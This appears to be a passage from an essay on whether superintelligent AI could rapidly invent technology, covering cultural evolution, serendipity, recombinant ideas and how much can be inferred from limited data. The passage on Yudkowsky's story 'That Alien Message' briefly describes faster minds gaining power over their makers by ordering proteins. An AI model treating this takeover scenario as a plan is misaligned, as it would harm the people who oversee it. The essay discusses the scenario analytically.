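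Ten cases is a small sample, and the anthropologist Dwight Read argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither the Oceanic nor the Tasmanian data support Henrich's model. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* gives Henrich's idea some support with a larger sample of 40 small farming and herding societies. Population in these societies statistically accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in their parts. But some of the influence may run the other way, since better tools feed more people. The pattern may also be weaker among hunter-gatherers, according to *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size*, which reviews mixed results.

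Premise 1 does not depend on whether the Tasmanians forgot their bone tools or found that they no longer needed them. Either way, two peoples with the same kind of brain ended up with very different equipment, so we cannot work out what people can do by looking only at their brains.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People might even improve a tool over generations without any of them understanding it. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), the anthropologist Maxime Derex and colleagues asked volunteers to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by sliding weights along its four spokes. Each person had five attempts and then passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later volunteers were no better than earlier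 ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. When volunteers could also pass on a written theory, the wheels did not improve any more, and the theories, which were usually incomplete, narrowed what the next person tried.

In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding improved along with the wheels. The original result may therefore depend on the details of the test. Even if it is right, a wheel with four movable weights is easy to improve by keeping whatever works. A machine with thousands of parts has far too many possible combinations for that method, and understanding would presumably help a great deal in choosing which to try.

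Another laboratory study suggests that a learner's mind can limit how much they gain from culture. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance increased over the generations only when each person saw a single predecessor's planes, and the increase was about the same as when people practised alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that the additional examples had overloaded people's working memory. If so, a learner with a much larger memory might learn more from the same culture.

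### Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. He thought that the human environment now limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably accomplish no more than a smart person does today.

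In the reply MIRI published, Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why these arguments would not also prove that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is also part of a larger system and depends on its surroundings, yet a related species developed language, science and spacecraft. A difference in brains must have made this possible, because chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn physics, even with books available.

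Yudkowsky answers Chollet's example of the child in the jungle by comparing culture to light. The part of the brain that handles vision develops badly in an animal raised in the dark, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Children have nearly always grown up among other people, so the brain could evolve to depend on company for some of its development. This is a good answer, because Chollet's example shows that upbringing is necessary but not how much of a person's ability comes from it.

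Yudkowsky also argues that needing some experience doesn't mean needing so much that it slows everything down. His example is the board game Go. A talented person who had to reinvent Go strategy alone would lose to any professional, because good players learn from a vast stock of earlier games. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played only against itself and surpassed all that human knowledge in three days. This is strong evidence that a fast learner can do without some inherited culture. But Go is an unusually favorable case, because the rules are fixed and a computer can play out the consequences of a move almost instantly, while a program that had to rediscover metalworking would need ore and a furnace.

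Chollet's boldest claim was that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, this would mean that thinking takes up about 98 percent of research time, which seems high for a field that spends so much time running experiments. But even if thinking takes up only half the time, progress would be almost twice as fast, so Chollet's claim still looks wrong.

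In a passage that Vinding quotes, Lukas Gloor, one of the two writers in the conversation about lions, credits both brains and culture for human power. He suggests that there is a threshold of intelligence beyond which a species can gain all the benefits of culture. Humans crossed it and chimpanzees did not, so a modest difference between brains led to an enormous difference in power. Gloor adds that AI might have a similar threshold, beyond which it could improve itself. Vinding replies that there is no single scale of intelligence on which to place such a threshold. People differ in how much they gain from their culture, sometimes because of their looks or voice, and in his account progress comes from crossing many thresholds in different abilities.

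The threshold view explains the human record better than a simple rule that the smarter species wins. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions without dominating them, and that leopards sometimes kill them. Below the threshold, being cleverer than one's neighbors seems to bring little power. But the same view makes the chimpanzee analogy a poor guide to the future, because most of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold that humans have already crossed. The history of apes and humans contains no evidence about whether a second threshold exists for machines.

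### Ability and achievement between people

People in a modern country have access to much the same culture, so comparing them is another way to test how much individual brains matter. Chollet argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world.

In *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007), the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined studies that had tested people's intelligence and recorded their success later in life. Intelligence correlated at nearly 0.6 with education, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, between 0.4 and 0.5 with occupational status, and only about 0.2 with income. It statistically accounted for about a third of the variation in education but only 4 percent of the variation in income (the squares of the correlations). Strenze concluded that intelligence is a powerful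 predictor of success, though not overwhelmingly better than school grades or the parents' social position.

The link between cognitive ability and wages may disappear among the highest earners. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a test for military service. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, a level that about one man in six exceeds. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than they did.

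This is good evidence that something other than ability separates the very rich from the fairly rich, but it is weaker evidence about achievement, because wages also reflect bargaining, connections and choice of career. For example, a mathematician who proves an important theorem may earn less than a mediocre banker.

Studies of exceptionally able children give more support to the view that intelligence matters. *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), by the psychologists Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, followed 320 people who had scored in about the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before the age of 13. By the age of 38, about 44 percent had a doctorate or a professional degree in medicine or law, and many held senior positions. Individual outcomes vary a great deal, however. In a blog post about Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak mentions William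 James Sidis, a child prodigy who spent much of his adult life in obscure jobs.

The usual counterexample is John von Neumann, whose contributions to mathematics, physics, economics and computing very few people have matched. Vinding agrees that he was a mathematical genius of the highest rank, but doubts that such a mind is suited to gaining power, and says that anyone looking for a brain built for world domination should examine a successful politician's. But Yudkowsky counts political skill as intelligence too, so IQ tests miss much of what he means by the word, and the weak correlation between IQ and income is poor evidence about intelligence in his sense.

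### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky's main objection to all these comparisons is that human brains hardly differ. Albert Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, and it probably had no new machinery. Suppose a complex mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favor the parts for what they do together. Complex abilities can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all the parts. Yudkowsky infers that all humans share the same basic mental design and make up a tiny part of the range of possible minds.

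If he is right, studies of human success have a serious limitation, because they compare people whose intelligence differs relatively little. When every car on a road travels at between 90 and 110 kilometres an hour, the traffic lights largely decide who arrives first. This does not mean that speed is unimportant, or that an aircraft would take as long as the cars, although an aircraft would need an airport.

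Vinding thinks the human range is wider than this picture suggests, and cites chess as evidence. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A beginner starts at around 300, an expert has at least 2,000, and Magnus Carlsen reached the human record of 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible player would rate about 3,600. On these figures, Carlsen is more than 2,500 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the estimated maximum. Computers also needed more than four decades, and a millionfold increase in computing power, to go from beating a novice in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

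The argument counts against the idea that all human ability fits into a tiny dot, at least for skills that people practise. But a beginner and Carlsen differ mainly in training, while Yudkowsky is talking about the brains people are born with. The rating scale also exaggerates how close Carlsen is to perfection. Elo ratings depend on results, and two nearly perfect players will usually draw, so ratings stop rising once few games can be won. Other tasks may leave much more room to improve on the best humans. Vinding himself says that chess does not represent the full range of abilities.

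The four decades are also hard to interpret, because they reflect how quickly programmers and chipmakers worked as much as how wide the human range is. AlphaGo Zero crossed the whole human range in Go in three days, although years of research had gone into its method.

### Faster minds and more of them

A machine might also have an advantage over a person without being cleverer. Barak, who agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, accepts that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and ran faster than the real one. People pass on knowledge slowly, and every newborn starts with none. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes, whereas a program might copy itself in seconds or minutes.

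Yudkowsky argues that human brains also work together inefficiently, because speech carries so little information. As evidence, he cites a 1999 game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, guided by four strong players. Programs that could exchange memories directly might avoid much of this inefficiency.

Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of what better copying would be worth. For a program that passes on its skills perfectly, α is zero, so even a single learner would slowly improve on average. Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to a million would less than double the gain per generation, from about 7.5 to 14.4 if β is 1. Identical copies might gain even less, since they would tend to make the same mistakes and discoveries.

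Faster generations would help more, because the gain comes once per generation. How short a generation can be depends on the skill. A program learning Go can try a new idea in seconds, but if it is learning to build better canoes, somebody has to carve each one and put it in the water.

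## Inventions nobody planned

The sceptics' third premise is that toolmakers often cannot tell in advance which tools will work. They find out by trial and luck, and sometimes learn only afterwards what a tool is good for. A canoe builder, for example, would not need to carve and launch so many boats if she could predict which would be fastest. If the premise is right, even a brilliant planner may have to wait for a useful accident.

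Serendipity is the discovery of something valuable that the discoverer was not looking for or did not foresee. In *Serendipity* (2016), the science policy researcher Ohid Yaqub sorted such discoveries by what the discoverer was looking for and what the discovery solved.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Someone looks for one thing and finds another | Investigators of a 1943 explosion found that mustard gas lowered soldiers' white blood cell counts, which led to chemotherapy |
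| Mertonian | Someone reaches the goal by an unexpected route | After a decade of trying to make rubber withstand heat, Charles Goodyear accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Bushian | Someone with no particular problem in mind solves an existing one | Wilhelm Roentgen was repeating another physicist's experiments when he noticed the glow that revealed X-rays |
| Stephanian | Someone finds an answer before there is a question | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but kept its shape, and later used the idea for safety glass in cars |

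A more intelligent inventor might need luck more for some of these inventions than for others. Goodyear knew what he wanted, so a chemist who understood how sulphur links rubber molecules could have chosen the mixture and the heat on purpose. Benedictus had no goal in mind when he dropped the flask, but someone trying to make safer windscreens might have thought of coating the glass without any accident.

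Yaqub's examples come mainly from the archive of sociologist Robert Merton, who suspected that many of the stories were exaggerations or legends. Merton collected them because they seemed lucky, so they are poor evidence of how often discovery depends on luck.

### What luck contributed to penicillin

In the usual account, the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming left dishes of staphylococcus, a common disease-causing bacterium, on his laboratory bench in London in the summer of 1928. A mold got into one dish, and Fleming noticed that the bacteria around it were breaking up. Blake's *The Penicillin Myth* describes several competing theories of what happened.

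Fleming was probably lucky with the weather as well as with the stray mold. Bacteriologists normally put a newly seeded dish in an incubator at body temperature for a day or so. According to the New York Review of Books, Ronald Hare, who had worked in the same department as Fleming, prepared a dish this way many years later and then added Fleming's mold, which had no effect. Penicillin works only on bacteria that are reproducing, so the mold has to start growing before they do. A forum post titled *The Penicillin Myth*, like Blake's essay, quotes Wikipedia's explanation that the laboratory happened to be cool enough for the mold early that August and warm enough for the bacteria later.

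Fleming also had to see that the spoiled dish was interesting. His earlier discovery of lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks up some bacteria, probably helped him recognise the effect. But that discovery also led him to mistake penicillin for a stronger lysozyme and miss its potential, according to *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving* by Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio. He could not have seen the effect without the dishes, nutrient jelly and bacterial cultures that his laboratory already used for other work.

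More than ten years later, it took deliberate effort by Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley to turn the observation into a medicine. Linda Hall Library's *Alexander Fleming* calls Heatley's part indispensable, though he did not share the Nobel Prize. A laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, then looked for molds that made more penicillin. In 1942 it sent an assistant, Mary Hunt, to search the markets, and she found a moldy cantaloupe. Much of the world's penicillin came from descendants of that mold, according to the American College of Physicians' *The Mold in Dr. Florey's Coat*.

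Nobody could have predicted which melon would have the best mold, but the laboratory could plan to examine a lot of moldy fruit. Similarly, a better thinker in 1928 might not have needed Fleming's accident if it had tested molds against bacteria systematically, but it would still have needed molds, dishes and time for the cultures to grow.

### Parts made for another purpose

The economist W. Brian Arthur describes new technologies as combinations of earlier ones. Patents seem to fit this description. A study quoted in Klein's *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (2015) found that most new patents combine existing technologies and that entirely new building blocks have become much rarer.

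Anyone planning a distant invention has to know which parts to develop first. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman call these parts stepping stones, and argue that they rarely resemble the goal. FoAM's reading notes on their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* include the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers built early computers with them, but the people who developed the tubes were not thinking about computers. Similarly, the Wright brothers needed an engine, but engines were first invented for other uses.

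In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley explain how a goal can mislead a search. Suppose a program trains a two-legged robot to walk by rewarding it for how far it gets. The robot may learn to fall as far forward as possible, which does not help it learn to walk. If the program instead rewards any new behavior, the robot soon runs out of new ways to fall and has to stay upright to do something different.

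In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested the idea with pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose pictures they like and the software produces random variations for them to choose from again. Some visitors had arrived at a butterfly and a skull this way. Woolley and Stanley made six of the site's pictures into targets and replaced the visitors with an automatic score for resemblance to the target. They ran the software 20 times for each picture, for up to 30,000 generations.

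| Target | Generations visitors originally took | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The skull's ancestors had looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, so a search for skull-like pictures would have discarded them.

This is good evidence that resemblance to a goal can be a bad guide, but weaker evidence about planning. Visitors to Picbreeder could look for anything interesting, while the software had to find one particular picture, which is harder by any method. Woolley and Stanley say that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. The software also changed its pictures at random, with no information about how to construct a skull. An engineer can reason backwards from the goal, starting with an aircraft, then working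 out the thrust it needs and the engine to provide it.

Language models can do some of this backward reasoning. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) reports that they can write intermediate questions that improve the chance of solving a hard problem, and that training makes them better at it. Stanley and Lehman accept that setting a goal works when the goal is only one stepping stone away. A better mind may see several stepping stones ahead, though nobody knows how many.

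### New uses for old drugs

Medicine offers a rare chance to count the uses people find for a tool after making it. Andriani and his co-authors took 83 drugs that US regulators approved between 1998 and 2000, and counted 430 further uses that had been found for them by 2013. They classified 179 of these, or 42 percent, as exaptations, meaning uses very different from the drug's original one. The term comes from biology, where it describes a feature that takes on a function it did not originally evolve for.

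Most of the drugs had no exaptations, but thalidomide had 45. It was originally a sedative, and its makers withdrew it in 1962 because it caused severe malformations in unborn children. In 1964, a doctor gave it to a patient with an agonising complication of leprosy, hoping only to sedate him, and the complication disappeared. Andriani and colleagues also judged how much each new use improved on existing treatment. About 95 percent of the most radical improvements were exaptations, though there were only about 20 of these improvements, and thalidomide accounted for seven.

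The 42 percent measures how different the uses were, not how surprising they were. The researchers excluded uses published before the drug went on sale, but a doctor may still have good reasons to try a drug on a very different disease. A more able mind might have found more such reasons. Andriani and colleagues argue that people could in principle deduce a new use if it depends on the same natural effect as the old one, and say that most exaptations do.

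Andriani and colleagues think deduction is impossible when the effect itself is unknown. For example, the tuberculosis drug Marsilid made patients unusually cheerful. It became the first antidepressant and led researchers to a previously unknown link between brain chemistry and depression. If Andriani and colleagues are right, better reasoning could have anticipated most of the new uses but not the few that opened up new fields. However, a better researcher might have found the link to brain chemistry without Marsilid, by studying the brain.

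Medical research also produces many results outside its original subject. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024) compared 1.2 million publications with the US government grants that funded them. About 70 percent of the publications belonged to at least one research or disease category that their grant did not. Excluding closely related categories lowers the share to 58 percent, according to Huxley's *The Random World*. But a paper can fall into another category without containing a lucky breakthrough. Horizons' *Unexpected discoveries* reports that grants for specific topics led to more unexpected findings than open ones. This may be because a narrow proposal covers fewer categories.

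### More ideas than anyone can test

If new ideas are combinations of old ones, an inventor may soon have too many combinations to try. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman based a model of economic growth on this observation. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the economics of innovation, illustrates it with an economy that has 100 ideas and can combine any two of them. There are 4,950 pairs, and if 1 percent are useful, the economy gains 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 new pairs, which add about 60 more ideas. Growth seems modest at first, but by the sixth round there are 1.6 million untested pairs, and by the seventh, 153 million.

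If each test costs $1 million, the entire US economic output of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for only 21 million tests. Before the seventh round, a shortage of ideas limits progress. From then on, the capacity to test and develop ideas limits it, and having more ideas makes no difference. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limits to growth lie less in producing new ideas than in turning them into something usable.

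A machine that only produced more ideas would therefore achieve little in this economy, but thinking can also help choose which ideas to test. If 1 percent of ideas work, always choosing correctly would produce 100 times as many successes as testing the same number at random. If one in a million works, the gain could be a millionfold. The sceptics' case is strongest where nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without testing it.

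The essay also describes a model by the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who estimated the returns to AI in research). In this model, inventors sort through all the combinations at no cost and develop only the promising ones. Good sorting becomes more valuable as technology improves, because fewer new combinations beat what already exists. If quality follows a bell curve and the best existing technology is one standard deviation above the average, about one new combination in six will beat it, but at five standard deviations, fewer than one in three million will.

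Other economists, Ajay Agrawal and colleagues, doubt that even AI could keep sorting through the possibilities forever. Just 266 ideas, combined in groups of any size, give about 10^80 possibilities, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could examine every combination, but an inventor doesn't have to. The mathematician Henri Poincaré said that useless combinations never occurred to him, and an engineer designing a bridge doesn't have to consider materials that obviously can't bear weight.

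### Inventions that arrive twice

Different people sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time, which would seldom happen if discoveries depended mainly on rare accidents. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. A recent example involves Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data, searches the scientific literature and forms hypotheses for up to 12 hours at a time. Its developers highlighted seven discoveries in *Kosmos* (2025), and three of them matched findings in other people's preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system had not consulted.

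Such coincidences suggest that a discovery becomes likely once its prerequisites exist, whoever makes it. In a model by Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), people simply combine and modify the goods they already have. This process is certain to produce a technological takeoff after a very long period of slow change, although nobody can predict who will start it. Individual luck therefore matters less and the other inputs matter more, since even a very clever inventor may have to wait for the right parts.

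The evidence from simultaneous invention also has weaknesses. Yaqub mentions a suggestion that some coincidences reflect how scientists settle disputes over who was first, which involves deciding whether two discoveries were the same. Two people inventing something in the same year also doesn't show that it was impossible earlier. Andriani and colleagues give the example of the rolling suitcase, whose inventor got the idea from seeing a heavy machine on wheels, long after people first owned both wheels and suitcases.

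### Rockets and satellites on paper

Sometimes a designer gets far ahead of what anyone can build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could go fast enough for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Tsiolkovsky's equation, ignoring gravity and air resistance, is:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

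A spacecraft must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape Earth. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen produces exhaust that moves at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to start at about 13 times its final weight. Gunpowder exhaust moves at only about 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to start at about 73,000 times its final weight. Tsiolkovsky could therefore reject gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without launching anything.

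The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites about 19 years early. He worked out that three of them, in fixed positions above the equator, could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world.

These cases show that serious inventions do not always need a lucky accident. But both designs relied on physics that people already understood, whereas the makers of Marsilid did not know about the effect that made it an antidepressant. Epoch AI admits that it selected these successes, and that the record might look much worse if the failed attempts were visible. Even with a design, people still had to develop the engines, fuel tanks and guidance systems. The long delays do not show how much time was necessary, because for much of that time few people had the money or the desire to build a space rocket.

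### Less luck or more attempts?

A stronger mind could depend less on luck in two ways: by choosing better experiments or by doing more of them. If each trial has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n trials is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1 percent chance of success per trial, it takes 459 trials to be 99 percent sure of at least one success. If better choices about what to try raise the chance to 5 percent, 90 trials are enough. Someone who cannot choose better can still run all 459, but has to pay for the extra materials and equipment.

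A stronger mind might also notice discoveries that others miss. According to Yaqub, about 500 people attended a demonstration of glowing gases in 1912, but only one of them, Georges Claude, realised that neon could be used in commercial lamps.

Recent AI systems seem to benefit both from making more attempts and from choosing them better. Scientists who worked with Kosmos reported that the number of valuable findings rose in proportion to the number of cycles it ran, up to the 20 they tested. This gain seems to have come more from making extra attempts than from choosing better ones. But Kosmos analyses existing data, so each attempt takes fewer resources than a new laboratory experiment.

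AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose computer programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its work on 67 mathematical problems. In an earlier test on more than 50 problems, it matched the best known result about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent of the time, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaEvolve makes many attempts, guided by what its language models have learned from existing mathematics and programs. It also pursues a measurable goal, the approach Lehman and Stanley distrust. This may have worked because many of the goals were improvements on known results and needed only a few intermediate steps.

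A machine can also look for surprises on purpose. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores data without a set question and favors the results that most change its expectations. On 21 collections of real data, it found 5 to 29 percent more results that a language model judged surprising than competing systems did. Two-thirds of its discoveries surprised human experts. But a surprising result may still be useless, and the system cannot detect an accident, such as mold growing in a dish, unless someone has recorded it.

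Automated laboratories could detect unexpected results themselves, but *Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025) warns that one designed purely for efficiency can easily miss them. The paper presents a system that looks for odd results in measurements of materials and helps researchers follow them up.

Running more copies of an AI may not raise the chances of an unplanned invention in proportion to the number of copies. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that training models to give answers people prefer makes their ideas less varied. It also points out that the models' training data leave out much of what scientists know from practice and from failed experiments, so an AI may repeat mistakes that nobody wrote down. A company with automated laboratories could fill part of this gap by recording its own failed experiments. It would have to run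 them first, but every copy could then learn from them.

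## What can be worked out without new observations

An AI could save equipment, materials and time if it learned more from existing observations and so needed fewer experiments. According to the first half of premise 4, these savings could not be large.

### A superintelligence watches an apple fall

Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change in brightness, one every second. Each star gets either brighter or dimmer, so each change conveys one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The changes stop after a month and a half, having conveyed about 4.2 million bits. Scientists study this pattern for ten years before a second one arrives, and a third comes ten years after that. They work out that the patterns are pictures of objects in five-dimensional space, and then how the objects move.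 By the fifth picture, they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations far from efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", he says, but it would be "under direct consideration".

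Yudkowsky accepts that one bit cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. At that rate, 30 bits are enough to cut a billion equally likely hypotheses down to one, while a mind that eliminated only a quarter of them with each bit would need 72. A few frames of video can contain millions of bits, but as Yudkowsky also says, repeated information adds nothing, and a bit doesn't help with a question it has no connection to. How much a mind could learn about gravity from the frames therefore depends on how many of their bits are related to gravity.

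The humans in the story also use information and equipment beyond the pictures. The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens, and half a billion years pass on Earth during three of their days. The humans develop a theory of the aliens' world by thinking, but to gain power over the aliens, they also read the aliens' physics papers, learn from the experiments in them and order the equivalent of proteins from alien laboratories.

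A commenter on *That Alien Message* objected that the humans in the story already had minds formed by a lifetime of rich experience, and that a mind that had only ever perceived the signals might go mad. Another suggested showing a general learning program three frames of a falling ball to see what it came up with. Yudkowsky replied that any AI able to pass this test would be too dangerous to test unless somebody had already made it safe.

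### What the frames contain

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, examined the claim about the apple in 2023. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would make the AI consider these theories fairly likely. Yudkowsky's words also allow a weaker reading, in which the AI merely thinks of the equations, but titotal objects that a monkey at a typewriter could produce those too. An idea is useful only if the AI has some reason to pick it out from all the others.

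According to titotal, a single frame rules out a vast number of possible worlds, though infinitely many remain. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, the AI could notice that markings near the middle have moved further than those near the edges, and that some have vanished on one side while others have appeared on the other. From this it could infer that the red patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that the apple is speeding up. After a few more, the AI would be fairly sure that the acceleration is constant, and it would learn very little from further frames.

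Constant acceleration is far from enough to establish Newton's theory, in which all masses attract one another with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The apple would look the same if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, if the ground pulled equally on everything, or if objects naturally sped up until something stopped them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, which makes it look more complicated than its rivals. The AI also could not see how gravity changes with distance, because gravity increases by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall, far too little for a webcam to detect.

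A video of two falling apples might even mislead the AI, because the apples fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other. Newton's law predicts a force between them, but for two 100-gram apples half a metre apart it is less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind to measure such a force, and titotal remarks that nobody performs this kind of experiment by accident.

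The evidence for general relativity is even harder to find in a video of an apple. Astronomers noticed a slight drift in Mercury's orbit after many years of telescope observations, and later photographed stars during an eclipse to show that the sun bends starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass in the post's pictures are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

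### The replies to titotal

Some readers replied that Newton's theory is not obviously simpler than Einstein's. Both theories fit the frames equally well, and a mind thoroughly familiar with curved spaces might not share the human preference for flat ones. titotal granted that general relativity might count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein did, but not for an AI with three pictures.

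*The Coherence Principle* (2026) supports titotal here. It proposes judging a new theory partly by how well it fits the principles that physicists have already confirmed. General relativity would have looked very unlikely by the physics of 1900, but better than Newton's theory to someone who already accepted special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of how motion affects measurements of space and time. So an AI might need to know special relativity first. *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) derives special relativity from reasoning available in the 18th and 19th centuries, and suggests that people could have found it much earlier. But such a derivation is much easier to find when you already know the result.

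Other readers pointed out that the frames record light as well as motion. Shadows, and the way a drop of water bends light, might lead the AI to the laws of electromagnetism and from there to relativity. titotal answered that a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, which is too little information to recover the light's spectrum.

One reader imagined an AI with enormous computing power that considers every possible set of physical laws and favors the simplest that fit the pictures it is given. The reader guessed that modern physics would take less than a kilobyte to describe, whereas the pictures contain megabytes. But the AI also has to explain why it is seeing an apple, which means describing a planet with apples, a camera, and how the camera turns light into numbers. Another reader argued that this description would be much longer than the laws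 of physics, so the AI might prefer stranger laws if they made the rest of the explanation shorter.

In 2022, the organiser of an online contest based on the story published a file without saying what it contained, and gave people two weeks to find the rule that had produced it. Participants worked out that it held 2,095 numbers and found the rule in two days. This is decent evidence that clever people can find a lot of structure in unexplained data. But the organiser thought the puzzle was too easy, because the numbers were in a standard format and the file included every step of the process. A video of an apple, by contrast, leaves out nearly all of the physics that made the apple.

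titotal seems to be right that the frames give no reason to believe either theory. Yudkowsky's weaker claim may still be true, since an AI that knew enough mathematics could have curved space on its list of ideas. It would need other observations to move the idea up the list.

### How little new data Einstein had

Einstein's work supports Yudkowsky better than the apple does. *LLMs can't jump*, by the Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026), points out that hardly any observations called for a new theory of gravity. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed the drift in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Einstein started from the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and worked on the theory from 1907 to 1915. He lost two of those years because he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann wrongly rejected equations that were nearly correct. A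 better thinker might have saved them without any new data.

However, Einstein depended on a lot of old data. Physicists had tried and failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light. Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally. These experiments took special equipment, so an AI with only a webcam could not have done them.

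Zahavy uses the same history to argue that language models cannot make discoveries of this kind. He thinks they are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deriving the consequences of assumptions, but cannot invent the assumptions. One way to test this is to train a model only on old texts and see whether it can make discoveries that came later. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the independent researcher Michael Hla did this with texts from before 1900. He then described to the model observations that had puzzled physicists at the time. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to quantum theory, but it mostly failed. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because a model trained only on old texts is presumably much less able than the leading ones.

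*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a more controlled test. A model trained on many examples of orbits learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different law for different parts of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens (small units of data) in the training set. Newton found the correct law with far fewer observations, which suggests that a better thinker can sometimes find a simple explanation with much less data.

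### How many observations a question needs

There is a limit to such savings. To tell two hypotheses apart, anyone needs roughly this many observations:

number of observations ≈ ln(1/δ) / D

Here δ is the acceptable chance of error and D measures how differently the hypotheses predict. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an observation has two possible outcomes, and one of them has a true probability of p but a probability of q under the rival hypothesis, then:

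D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a coin is fair, and somebody wants to rule out that it lands heads 51 percent of the time. D, the average evidence each toss gives against that hypothesis, is about 0.0002, so ruling it out with a 1 percent chance of error takes about 23,000 tosses. If the rival hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, D is about 0.51 and about nine tosses are enough.

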